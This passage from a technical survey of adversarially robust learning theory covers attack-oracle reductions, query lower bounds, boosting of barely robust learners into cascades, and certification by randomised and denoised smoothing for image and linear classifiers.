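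| Method | Training examples | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | lit/ε | lit/ε |
| CycleRobust | lit/ε | lit²/ε |
| CycleRobust with the 2019 learner | d·d*²/ε | 2^(d²·d*²)·lit + d·d*²/ε |
| CycleRobust with bagging | d·d*/ε | d·d*²·lit/ε |

The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the terms for δ. Bagging also makes the artificial predictors unnecessary, because it never has to list or reweight perturbations. This helps in practice because a real attack is more likely to work on an ordinary trained predictor than on one that looks up stored patterns.

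The results are weaker in the agnostic setting. Montasser and colleagues give a weighted-voting method that reaches error 2·OPT + ε with about lit/ε² examples and m² queries. To reach OPT + ε, they again start from the largest subset of the training set that some hypothesis fits robustly. They find it by running CycleRobust on every subset, which takes about 2^m·lit queries.

### How many queries are unavoidable

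The argument with 1,024 points is a variant of a lower bound from the same 2021 paper. The original bound applies to any class that contains many thresholds, meaning that some of its hypotheses act like thresholds on some ordered set of inputs. If the class contains K thresholds, a learner needs at least log₂(K − 1)/2 queries even if it knows the distribution D exactly, so more training data cannot replace the queries.

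Every class contains at least ⌊log₂ lit⌋ thresholds. If lit is infinite, no finite number of queries is enough for all perturbation maps. With a perfect attack oracle, a class is therefore robustly learnable exactly when lit is finite, whereas a learner that knows U needs only d to be finite.

For thresholds on a finite set, the lower bound is proportional to lit, so the single-pass reduction is close to optimal. For other classes, the lower bound can be far below the number of queries the reduction makes. A Littlestone dimension of 1,024 guarantees only ten thresholds, which gives a lower bound of two queries. Montasser and colleagues left open whether every class needs a number of queries proportional to lit.

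### Attacks that miss mistakes

Montasser and colleagues also studied attacks that may fail to find an existing mistake. If a predictor is already in use and the learner can update it after every successful attack, the mistake bound limits the number of successful attacks to M. This holds even if the attacker changes its method over time.

If the predictor cannot change after release, the single-pass reduction can train it against a particular attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained predictor has an error of at most ε against that attack, though a stronger attack may still fool it often. If the training attack finds a mistake with probability at least 1/2 whenever one exists, an error of ε against it implies a robust risk of at most 2ε. Without a known minimum success rate for the attack, the error against it gives no upper bound on the robust risk.

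### Building the online learner from ERM calls

A developer who has only an ordinary learner could try to build an online learner from it. Work from 2023 and 2024 showed how to do this with an ERM, but the resulting learner makes up to 2^O(lit) mistakes. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable, because for any online learner that makes finitely many ERM calls and has no other information about the class, there is a class on which it makes on the order of 2^lit mistakes on average.

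Their proof uses 2^lit points that follow a threshold rule in an unknown order. The learner sees the points one at a time, and random real numbers determine where the later points lie. With probability 1, a finite number of ERM calls never involves a point the learner has not yet seen. The learner must therefore guess each new label and is wrong half the time. For lit = 10, it makes about 512 mistakes, whereas a learner that knows the class makes at most ten.

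An online learner built from ERM calls still gives a robust learner whose bound on examples and queries does not depend on |U|. But increasing M from 10 to 2^10 raises that bound, for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, from about 1,060 to about 203,000. For thresholds with 64-bit numbers, M would be about 2 × 10^19. The 2025 lower bound applies to online learners, so it does not rule out a robustness reduction that uses ERM in some other way.

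Knowing the class does not necessarily make online learning fast either. The Standard Optimal Algorithm must compare Littlestone dimensions, and Attias and colleagues note that even approximating the Littlestone dimension within a constant factor is computationally intractable.

ERM is more useful when the learner knows all the points in advance and is missing only the labels. For thresholds in an unknown order on T points, Attias and colleagues gave a randomised learner that makes on the order of log T mistakes and log T ERM calls. Li (2026), in *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds*, proved that deterministic learners can need far more calls. If the ERM always returns the hypothesis with the shortest run of positive labels that fits the data, then mistakes and calls together number at least T − 1 in the worst case. With a million points, a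 deterministic learner that makes 20 mistakes in that case needs at least 999,979 calls. If the ERM instead returns the middle threshold among those that fit, a deterministic learner needs only 20 calls for the same million points and makes at most 20 mistakes.

These results reveal a gap in Montasser and colleagues' sketch of a proof that a reduction with an ERM may need |U| queries. In the sketch, B knows a pool of 2k points, made up of k perturbations of a negative example and k of a positive one. The ERM returns thresholds on a hidden random ordering of the points that puts the negative ones first, and it labels as few points negative as the data allow. The sketch wrongly assumes that each call reveals the label of at most one point. B can pick a random point, label it −1, and call the ERM. The returned threshold also labels every earlier point −1, so B can count them to find the chosen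 point's position. By repeating this, B can find the boundary between the halves after about log k calls on average, without asking the mistake oracle. The proof with 1,024 points avoids this problem because B already knows the order.

### Problems that are easy to learn but intractable to learn robustly

The bounds on calls and queries do not limit the running time of the base learner or the oracle. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck et al., 2018) shows why this matters. It describes problems that have an efficient ordinary learner and whose data contain enough information to find a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find one.

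The proof applies to statistical query algorithms, which query averages over the distribution, such as how often a feature occurs together with a positive label, and receive approximate answers rather than individual examples. Many standard learning methods can work this way, but some algorithms cannot, so the proof does not rule out every efficient method.

A simplified problem shows why such results do not contradict the reductions. Each input is a string of bits plus one extra bit that repeats the label. Suppose that one of 2^100 rules determines the label from the string, and that no efficient algorithm can learn these rules. The adversary may flip the extra bit, so |U| = 2. An ordinary learner can read the extra bit and make no mistakes on clean data, but a robust learner has to find the rule. About a thousand examples are enough to learn it with 10% error, though trying all the rules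 would take up to 2^100 steps.

The general reduction would call its base learner on an inflated dataset, which contains every string once with the correct extra bit and once with the wrong one. The learner that reads the extra bit is wrong on half of these points, so it fails the reduction's requirement of error at most 1/3 on every distribution that some hypothesis in H fits. A learner that tries every rule meets the requirement, and the reduction calls it few times because |U| is 2, but each call is extremely slow.

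In general, the reduction runs in polynomial time if the base learner and the sampling oracle do, and if d, d* and log |U| are polynomial in the size of the problem. When robust learning is intractable, at least one of these conditions must fail, even if the base learner is fast on clean data.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Robust risk* assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power, but real attackers have limited computing power to find a harmful perturbation. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) starts from a classifier with a small error α and a much larger robust risk β against an adversary who changes a few coordinates of the input. It constructs a related problem and classifier for which efficient attackers cause an error of at most α, while unlimited attackers still reach about β. The paper also proves that any substantial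 gap between the two can exist only if computationally hard problems do. This guarantee is weaker than low robust risk, and a perfect attack oracle would not certify the classifier because harmful perturbations still exist.

### Linear predictors

Halfspaces, another name for linear predictors, are a class for which efficient robust learning is possible. A linear predictor has a weight vector w and labels an input x as +1 if w·x > 0 and −1 otherwise. For many perturbation sets, a simple formula finds the worst perturbation. If U(x) contains all points within distance r of x, then the lowest value of y(w·z) over U(x) is

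y(w·x) − r‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The predictor is robust on (x, y) if this value is positive. For w = (3, 4), x = (2, 1) and y = +1, the value is 10 − 5r, so the predictor is robust for every r below 2.

The worst perturbation is just as easy to find for the small colour image with 17^3,072 perturbations. It moves each of the 3,072 colour values by eight steps in the direction that lowers y(w·z). A program can compute it in 3,072 operations, so the program can implement a perfect attack oracle without listing the perturbations.

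RERM then has to find a w with y(w·z) > 0 for every perturbation z of every training example. Each perturbation contributes one linear inequality, and there may be infinitely many. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm from optimisation, needs only one violated inequality at a time. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains a suitable w and tests the centre. If the oracle returns a mistake, the corresponding inequality rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The method then encloses the rest in an ellipsoid of smaller volume and repeats.

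Montasser and colleagues describe a 2020 paper in which Montasser, Surbhi Goel, Ilias Diakonikolas and Srebro used this method to learn halfspaces robustly and efficiently in the realizable setting, for a broad range of perturbation sets. The algorithm needs a separation oracle for U, which checks whether a point belongs to a perturbation set and, if not, returns a plane that separates the two.

The Littlestone dimension of halfspaces with real-valued weights is infinite, so the number of queries cannot be bounded without a further condition. This algorithm's query count depends on the number of bits needed to describe the problem. With limited precision, the set of robust weight vectors cannot be arbitrarily thin, so the ellipsoid method finds a vector in it after a limited number of cuts.

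The method is efficient in theory but can be slow. With p weights, each cut reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(p + 1))). If the robust weight vectors contain a ball whose radius is e^(−20) times that of the starting ball, the standard bound is 40p(p + 1) cuts. For the 3,072 colour values, this is about 380 million cuts, and each one updates a matrix with more than nine million entries.

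An efficient RERM for halfspaces also makes bagging efficient, since d* is proportional to d. Noisy labels are harder because there may be no halfspace that fits the data. In his 2023 thesis, Montasser also considers random classification noise, in which each label has the same probability of being flipped.

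## Starting from a learner that is robust on a small share of examples

The reductions so far start from a learner with no robustness, but many training methods already produce predictors that resist attacks on some inputs. In early 2022, the best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard were robust on about 66% of images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and on about 38% in ImageNet. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, proved that a reduction can start from a learner that is robust on only a small share β of the examples, such as 10%, and reach robustness on 90% or more, with a number of calls that does not depend on |U|. Their result requires the learner's robustness on that small share to hold against a larger perturbation set than U.

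### Barely robust learning

The larger set, written U⁻¹(U)(x), contains every input that shares at least one perturbation with x. If U(x) is the ball of radius r around x, then U⁻¹(U)(x) is the ball of radius 2r.

A barely robust learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis h that meets two conditions:

- For at least a share β of the examples, h gives the same label to every input in U⁻¹(U)(x).
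- h mislabels at most a share ε′ of the unperturbed examples.

The learner must achieve this on every distribution for which the true labelling has zero robust risk against U. The first condition only requires a constant label, not a correct one, so a predictor that always answers +1 meets it with β = 1. The second condition rules out constant predictors unless nearly all examples have the same label. ε′ must also be smaller than β, because otherwise h could be wrong on every example on which it is robust.

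Ordinary boosting works for a learner that is robustly correct on more than half of the examples under every weighting. α-Boost can then count robust mistakes, as it does in boosted bagging. Its guarantee relies on most of the predictors being robust on each training example, which is impossible when the learner is robust on only a small share β of examples. Suppose 100 predictors are each robust on 10 of 100 examples. Together they give 1,000 robust answers, and a majority takes 51, so at most 19 examples can have a robust majority. The vote may still be right on other examples if the predictors err at different perturbations, but the assumptions don't ensure this.

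### Filtering, retraining and the cascade

The algorithm of Blum and colleagues, β-RoBoost, avoids voting and uses each predictor only where it is robust. For a target robust risk of ε, it works as follows:

1. Call the learner on m examples from D to get h_1.
2. Draw new examples from D, and discard every example on which an earlier predictor is robust against U⁻¹(U). Continue until m examples remain.
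3. Call the learner on these m examples to get the next predictor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T predictors. Stop early if step 2 takes more than 4m/ε draws, because hardly any non-robust examples are then left.

(The published pseudocode appears to allow 4/ε draws for each of the m examples separately. With many examples, one of them would often exceed that limit by chance and stop the algorithm too soon.)

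The result is a cascade, which tries the predictors in order. Given a test input z, it first evaluates h_1 on every input that the adversary could have turned into z. If the adversary can move an input anywhere within a ball of radius r, these are all the inputs within r of z. If h_1 gives them all the same label, the cascade outputs that label. Otherwise h_1 abstains, and the cascade moves on to h_2.

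If h_t is robust at x against U⁻¹(U), it answers at every perturbation z of x, because every input that could have become z shares that perturbation with x and so belongs to U⁻¹(U)(x), where h_t is constant. Whenever h_t answers at a perturbation of x, its answer is h_t(x), because x is one of the inputs that the cascade checks. The adversary can therefore influence which predictor answers, but not the answer a given predictor gives.

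With examples at −3 and 3 on the line and shifts of −1, 0 or +1, the enlarged set allows shifts of up to 2. Suppose h_1 is the threshold at 2.5. It is robust at −3 because it is constant from −5 to −1, but it is not robust at 3 because it is not constant from 1 to 5. The filter keeps only the example at 3, and the learner may return the threshold at −5, which labels everything from 1 to 5 as +1. If the adversary moves 3 to 2, the cascade checks 1, 2 and 3. The first threshold gives them different labels and abstains, and the second labels them all +1. If the adversary moves −3 to −2, the first threshold answers −1, so the cascade never uses the second threshold, which would be wrong there.

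### Fifty-three calls

Each predictor is robust on at least a share β of the examples that the filter has left. After T rounds, at most (1 − β)^T of all examples have no robust predictor. The cascade can also fail if a predictor answers wrongly, which requires that it mislabels the unperturbed x. In round t this affects at most a share ε′ of the remaining examples, or ε′(1 − β)^(t−1) of all examples. Adding up these shares gives

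R_U ≤ ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

Since (1 − β)^T ≤ e^(−βT), the second term is at most ε/2 when T = ln(2/ε)/β. The first term is also at most ε/2 when the error ε′ is βε/2. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, T = 5.3/0.1 = 53 calls.

The number of calls does not depend on the size of U because the reduction never builds or reweights perturbed examples. The base learner handles the perturbations, even infinitely many of them. This is consistent with the lower bound of log |U| calls because the base learner in that proof is not barely robust. Its hypotheses all label x⁺ and x⁻ differently, so none is robust at either input against the enlarged set.

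The algorithm makes few calls, but it needs a very accurate learner. With these values, the learner may mislabel only one in 2,000 unperturbed examples, even on the difficult examples left by the filter. The filter also uses a lot of data. The bound of 4mT/ε draws is 21,200m here, although the expected number is about 2,400m if each round removes exactly 10% of what remains. Only the examples that the filter keeps need labels, because the filter checks whether a predictor is constant around x, which does not depend on the label of x. A variant needs labels only for the first m examples. It trains a predictor on them and uses it to label the rest, which requires a learner that tolerates a few wrong labels.

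Blum and colleagues also relax the accuracy requirement by running β-RoBoost only until the robust risk is 1/3 and then applying α-Boost to the resulting cascades. The learner's error then has to be at most β/6, or 1.7% for β = 0.1, whatever the final target. Each cascade takes 18 calls, but α-Boost needs about 48 ln m cascades for m training examples. For a million examples, that makes about 12,000 calls. Blum and colleagues left open whether the learner's error has to shrink with β.

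### Why robustness against U alone is not enough

Any robust learner can be turned into a barely robust one in this sense, so requiring robustness at twice the radius is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose h has robust risk at most ε against U. Let g output +1 on the enlarged set of every input where h is robust and positive, and −1 everywhere else. Then g is robust against the enlarged set on those inputs. It also agrees with h on the inputs where h is robust and negative, since these share no perturbation with the positive ones. The same construction works with the labels exchanged, and choosing the more common label gives β = (1 − ε)/2 with an error of at most 2ε.

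Sometimes no accurate predictor can achieve a share above about one half. If the adversary on the line may shift −3 and 3 by up to 2, the threshold at 0 is robust on both examples. But the enlarged sets, −7 to 1 and −1 to 7, overlap, so no predictor that labels both examples correctly can be constant on both sets. Together, the two results turn a learner that is robust on 10% of examples at radius 2r into one that is robust on nearly all of them at radius r, and then into one that is robust on almost half of them at radius 2r.

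Robustness on half of the examples against U alone is not enough. Blum and colleagues prove this with infinitely many triples of inputs, each made up of a positive input x⁺, a negative input x⁻ and a point z that is a perturbation of both. The class contains every hypothesis that labels all the x⁺ and x⁻ correctly, with arbitrary labels for the points z. D can include x⁺ but not x⁻ from a triple if the target labels z as +1, and x⁻ but not x⁺ if it labels z as −1. A learner that labels each z by a coin toss makes no mistakes on unperturbed examples and is robust on half of them on average. But no learner can do better than guess on triples outside the training set, so none can achieve robust risk below 1/2 when D covers enough triples.

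The published proof shows the share of one half only on average, but the definition requires it with high probability. For example, if D contains a single example, the coin toss makes the learner robust on all of D or on none of it. A small change fixes this for every β below 1/2. The learner memorises the correct label of z for each triple in its training set and tosses coins only for the others. With enough data, each unseen triple has little weight, so the share of successful guesses is close to one half.

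The class in this example has infinite VC dimension. Any such counterexample must, because the 2019 improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite d. Robust learning of those classes is therefore possible without a barely robust learner, but having one can greatly reduce the number of calls.

### Experiments with linear classifiers

Montasser tested β-RoBoost in his thesis with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear predictors trained to keep the examples far from the decision boundary. The datasets were make_moons, which consists of artificial points in two interlocking crescents, and MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, here classified as odd or even. The adversary could move each input by up to a fixed distance, smaller than the distance between any two examples with different labels. Certification is easy here because there is a formula for a linear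 predictor's worst perturbation. The table compares the robust accuracy of one SVM with that of a cascade of two.

| Dataset | Radius | One SVM | Cascade of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| make_moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The last row is the most relevant, because a single SVM is robust on less than half of the images there and ordinary boosting has no guarantee. But the evaluation code published with the thesis does not measure the cascade's robust accuracy exactly for this row. It can overstate the accuracy because it passes an image on to the second SVM whenever the first SVM mislabels it and the image lies within the radius of the first SVM's boundary. An adversary could push such an image further from the boundary, so that the first SVM outputs the wrong label instead of passing the image on. The code can also understate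 the accuracy, because it can count an image as lost even if no single perturbation defeats both SVMs. The net effect on the 70.12% is unclear.

### Certifying where a network is robust

For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest using adversarial training at radius 2r, then training the next network only on the training examples where the previous one is not robust at that radius. The main obstacle is determining where a network is robust. A failed attack does not prove robustness, and an exact check is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Montasser argues that any efficient method of robust learning seems to need efficient certification, since otherwise it cannot compute the robust loss. The cascade also needs certification at test time, for up to 53 networks per input in the example above, whereas a majority vote only has to evaluate its members.

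Practical certifiers are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify a non-robust input but may miss a robust one. Such misses can break the cascade's guarantee, which requires that a certifier confirming radius 2r at x also confirm radius r at every z within r of x. Otherwise, a later network may label z. Certifiers based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change, meet this requirement. They confirm radius r when the top label's lead over the others exceeds Lr. If the lead exceeds 2Lr at x, it still exceeds Lr at z, because it can shrink by at most Lr over a distance of r.

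### Cascades and ensembles of neural networks

A similar cascade for neural networks predates the theory. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained each new network on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per colour value, they reported that the cascade lowered the certified robust error of their best network from 46.1% to 36.4% but raised the ordinary error from 31.7% to 35.9%.

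Their cascade used the radius r for both filtering and prediction, and treated an input as certified if any one network certified it. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that such certificates can be false. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96%, but the paper's attack reduced its accuracy to 11%. The best single network had a certified accuracy of over 95%.

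Mangal and colleagues write that the attacked cascades are almost always less robust than their best single network. Their results show this for only seven of the fifteen cascades, and all seven are on MNIST. On all seven CIFAR-10 cascades, the accuracy under attack stayed above the single network's certified accuracy. This does not prove those cascades are better, because a stronger attack could lower their accuracy further.

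The paper lists β-RoBoost among the affected methods, but its counterexample does not contradict the theorem of Blum and colleagues. In the counterexample, the first network abstains at x and predicts the wrong label at a nearby point x′. Because the network certifies radius r at x′ and x lies within that radius, it must also mislabel x, and the theorem limits how often this happens. The collapse on MNIST probably has another cause, because the best single network mislabels only about 1% of clean images. An adversary can move an image to a point where the first network no longer certifies radius r, so the prediction comes from a network trained only on leftover examples. Robustness at radius 2r prevents this.

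The theorem bounds the average risk and does not certify individual inputs, but its proof suggests a sound certificate. The cascade is robust at x if some h_t is robust there against the enlarged set and every earlier predictor gives x the same label as h_t. At any perturbation of x, the cascade's output then comes from h_t or an earlier predictor, and in either case it is the label h_t gives x. Mangal and colleagues instead propose a weighted vote, which certifies an input only if the winning label would still win if all the uncertified votes went to its strongest rival. In their hypothetical example, three classifiers that are each robust on 50 of 100 inputs produce a vote that is robust on 75. Three such classifiers cannot guarantee more under this rule, because each certified input requires two of their 150 robust predictions.

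Current networks are far from the accuracy that the theorem requires. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for a 2025 defence called EMFF. On CIFAR-10, a network with this defence correctly classifies 86.1% of clean images and 49.1% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, when changes of up to 8/255 are allowed. Even if β were 0.49 at twice that radius, the relaxed version of the theorem would allow an error of only about 8% on clean images, but this network's error is 13.9%. On CIFAR-100, the network's error on clean images (39.7%) is larger than its robust accuracy (26.2%), so the bound ε′/β exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

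The 2018 cascades point to the same difficulty. In the best CIFAR-10 cascade, ordinary misclassification accounted for 35.9 of the 36.4 percentage points of reported robust error, so adding more networks of the same kind could have helped very little, even if all the certificates had been valid.

Recent ensemble methods use parts of this approach. *Learning from Peers* (2025) trains several networks together and gives more weight to examples on which the other networks disagree, much as boosting does. It reports better robustness against attacks than earlier ensembles on CIFAR-10, with slightly lower accuracy than the best of them. *CEAR* (2026) combines five networks trained on noisy images and certifies the ensemble by randomised smoothing, which bases each prediction on many noisy copies of the input. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 51% at a radius of 0.5, higher than a single smoothed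 network's. Neither method trains a network only on the examples where the others fail. Blum and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether adversarial training would remain barely robust on those examples, as β-RoBoost requires.

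## Smoothing a standard classifier or learner

A cascade needs a certifier to determine where each network is robust, but certifying a large network exactly is intractable. Randomised smoothing, which CEAR uses for its certificates, avoids this problem by replacing the network with a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. The vote's robustness follows from how consistently the network classifies those copies, regardless of the network's internal structure.

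### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, which may have more than two classes. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, and returns the class that f is most likely to output. Suppose f outputs the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer at every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

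R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The worst case in the proof is the classifier that loses its majority fastest as x moves. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of movement. If it classifies 90% of the noisy copies correctly, its boundary is 1.28σ from x, so with σ = 0.5 the vote changes only after x has moved 0.64. The formula is tight because this linear classifier fits everything known about f, so certifying a larger radius would require more information than p_A and p_B.

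Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They run f on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A, and set p_B = 1 − p_A. The resulting certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.1%.

### Adding a denoiser

Networks trained on clean images usually do badly on noisy ones. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet network and could certify correct answers at radius 0.5 for only 4% of images. Cohen and colleagues had avoided this problem by training their network on noisy images, but that rules out using an existing classifier as it is.

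Salman and colleagues instead put a denoising network in front of the unmodified classifier. The two together form a new base classifier, so the radius formula still applies. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defence adds, which is much easier than removing an adversary's perturbation.

Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser first to reconstruct clean images and then to preserve the label that the classifier gives to the clean image. The second stage requires either access to the classifier's gradients or substitute classifiers to train on. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 33% with gradient access and 31% with substitutes, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images. The researchers also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services without knowing anything about the underlying models.

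Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without further training. They match σ to a noise level in the diffusion process and denoise in a single step. Using the usual several hundred steps is slower and made the classifier less accurate, probably because each step adds fresh noise and destroys some information about the original image. Their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71%, 14 percentage points above the previous best. At radius 3, it was 13%, while the best specially trained network reached 23%.

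Later work varies the denoiser or adapts the classifier to it. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) needs no training images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to denoising in several steps. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues observe that a diffusion model misestimates part of the noise, so the classifier receives slightly distorted images. They fine-tune the classifier on the distortions that harm its predictions most, and report a new state of the art. The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet.

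| Method | Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | Unmodified | 33% | 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | Unmodified | 71% | 54% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so its figure for radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine points. A fairer comparison is with the same classifier fine-tuned on random distortions, which reached 68%, 59% and 22%. The image models also improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, which explains part of the progress.

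These radii are small compared with the distances that some of the adversaries considered so far can move an image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An adversary who changes all 3,072 values of the small colour image by 8 steps moves it a distance of 1.74. For a 224 by 224 image, the distance is 12.2, four times the largest radius in the table.

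### A stable answer can be wrong

Montasser and colleagues contrast denoised smoothing with their own reduction. Smoothing takes one finished predictor and returns an answer with a radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct or that the radius is as large as the developer wants. The smoothed predictor may have a high robust risk even if the original makes very few mistakes on clean data. The reduction bounds the robust risk, but it needs a learning algorithm that it can call repeatedly.

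Smoothing leaves the threshold at 2.5 unchanged for any σ, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Cohen and colleagues prove that the same is true of every linear predictor. At the positive example 3, the certified radius is exactly 0.5, too small to protect against an adversary who can shift inputs by 1. If the adversary moves the example to 2, the smoothed classifier answers −1, and this wrong answer also has a valid certified radius of 0.5. A reduction, by contrast, can call the learner again and obtain a different threshold.

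Certified accuracy accounts for correctness, but a developer has to measure it after training, on labelled test data. A reduction's theorem instead bounds the robust risk in advance, if its assumptions hold.

### Counting queries to the predictor

Smoothing needs no further learner calls once the classifier exists. Most of its computation comes at test time, when certifying one input takes 100,100 queries to the predictor. In 2019, this took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At the CIFAR-10 rate, certifying all 10,000 test images takes about a billion queries and 42 hours. Carlini and colleagues used a faster processor but larger networks, which processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 noisy copies of an image took two minutes.

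The number of queries also limits the radius that can be certified, even if f gives the same answer on every noisy copy. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 1.5σ for 100 queries, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Salman and colleagues used 100 queries per image and σ = 0.25 for the commercial services, so at this confidence level they could not have certified a radius above 0.375.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 queries, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 queries, it abstained on 1%. PatchCleanser, which also wraps a trained classifier, starts with only 36 queries because its masks come from a fixed list.

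*LipNeXt* (2026), which certifies networks through their Lipschitz constants, objects that smoothing's certificates are occasionally false and that making them more reliable takes many more queries. The first objection matters if a guarantee has to be absolute. The second is weaker than it sounds, because when all the noisy copies agree, the number of queries needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure rate. Reducing the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the number of queries.

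In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the queries with a calculation that treats the network as approximately linear around x. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, their confidence bound applies to the approximate distribution of the network's answers, so the certificate is reliable only if the approximation is accurate. The linear approximation assumes short noise vectors, but noise with σ = 0.25 on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical length of 97. Their certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

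### From noisy error to robust risk

Cohen and colleagues describe smoothing as a way to reduce robust classification to ordinary supervised learning. A short calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose that a learner trained on noisy examples returns a predictor with error ε₀ on new noisy examples. The smoothed predictor is right everywhere within distance r of x if the original one is wrong on less than a share Φ(−r/σ) of the noisy copies of x. By Markov's inequality, its robust risk against perturbations shorter than r is therefore at most

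ε₀ / Φ(−r/σ).

For σ = r, the denominator is 0.159, so an error of 1% on noisy examples gives a robust risk of at most 6.3%. For σ = r/2, the same error gives a bound of 44%.

This takes one learner call, and the bound contains neither |U| nor the number of dimensions. But the learner may be unable to make ε₀ small, because Gaussian noise can move an input across any decision boundary, so even a perfectly robust hypothesis may not fit the noisy data. Robust realizability only ensures that some hypothesis is correct within distance r of each example, while the noise in p dimensions has a typical length of σ√p, which is far more than r when p is large.

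### Learning with tolerance

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, solve this problem with bounded noise and a slightly easier goal. The adversary can move each input by up to r, so U(x) is a ball of radius r. The learner competes with the best hypothesis for a larger ball V(x) of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. Its robust risk must satisfy

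R_U ≤ OPT_V + ε,

where OPT_V is the lowest robust risk against V that hypotheses in H can reach. Ashtiani and colleagues argue that developers rarely know the exact size of the perturbations they want to resist, so competing at a slightly larger radius loses little.

Their perturb-and-smooth learner works in the realizable setting for V, where OPT_V = 0. It has three steps:

1. Replace each training example's input with a random point from its larger ball V(x), keeping the label.
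2. Call an ordinary PAC learner once on these m points to get a hypothesis h.
3. Label each test input z with the majority label that h gives in the ball of radius γr around z.

The realizability assumption ensures that some hypothesis in H fits all the perturbed points, so the ordinary learner's guarantee applies. Suppose the smoothed predictor is wrong at some z in U(x). Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. This ball lies entirely within V(x) and takes up a share (1 + 1/γ)^(−p) of its volume, so h must be wrong on at least half that share of V(x). If h has error ε₀ on perturbed examples, Markov's inequality gives

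R_U ≤ 2 (1 + 1/γ)^p × ε₀.

On the line, let r = 1 and γ = 0.5. For the positive example at 3, V runs from 1.5 to 4.5 and U from 2 to 4. A threshold makes a robust mistake at 3 only if it lies above 2, and it is then wrong on everything from 1.5 to 2, which is one sixth of V. The proof gives the same limit, ½ · (1 + 1/0.5)^(−1) = 1/6.

Smoothing leaves these thresholds unchanged, but it matters for classes like the one that no proper learner can learn robustly. The hypotheses in that class are wrong only at isolated points, and a majority vote over a small ball around each point removes these mistakes. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* proves that proper learners can fail even with tolerance, for a class with d = 1 and ordinary Euclidean balls, so the learner must be able to output a classifier outside H.

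Without tolerance, the method can fail on a simple problem. Ashtiani and colleagues place two equally likely examples with opposite labels at −1 and 1, and let an adversary move each by any distance less than 1. Only a threshold at 0 is robust. Random perturbations almost never land exactly on 0, so the learner cannot find this threshold, and any other threshold near 0 has a robust risk of 1/2. Tolerance excludes this case because the larger balls overlap.

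### The price of one ordinary call

To reach robust risk ε, the base learner's error must be smaller than ε by a factor proportional to (1 + 1/γ)^p. The perturb-and-smooth learner therefore needs on the order of

(1 + 1/γ)^p × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε training examples.

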